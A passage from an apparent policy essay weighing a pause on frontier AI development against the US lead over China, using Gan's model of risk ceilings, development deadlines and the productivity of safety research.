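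American rules would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Amodei estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind. They would also slow down somewhat, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

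### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Governments may want to promise both that AI will stay below some level of risk and that slowing down won't let a rival take the lead. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when they can keep both promises. That depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's example, the monthly risk from the most capable model, without any new safety knowledge, is about 57 times the permitted ceiling. Safety researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a developer gave them all its compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least

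5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

divided by a, where a is how productive safety research really is compared with Gan's estimate. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the developer can afford to finish 12 months late before a rival overtakes it, which gives 30 months in total. Both promises are impossible to keep if a is below 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30). With a lead of only six months, the lower end of Amodei's range for China, the minimum rises to about 0.72.

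These are the minimum requirements, since a developer that gives everything to safety research never builds the model. Gan therefore tests a workable plan, in which the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original path a year late, with all the spare compute going to safety (last column of the earlier table). The developer keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. At exactly that value, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the original full-speed scenario.

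The estimate behind these figures is a guess. Gan chose it so that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the reduction that the AI Futures Project judged strict safety rules could achieve. If safety research is really half as productive as Gan assumed, no rule can keep both danger and delay as low as promised, and a government would have to decide in advance which to accept more of.

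The plan would also be ruinous for a company. Customers would get no service for 30 months, although Gan puts the loss at only 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose about 4% of that value under a version with 7.5 months devoted only to safety research. Given its existing computing commitments, Anthropic could not go 7.5 months without sales unless investors or a government paid its bills, or its suppliers agreed to wait for payment.
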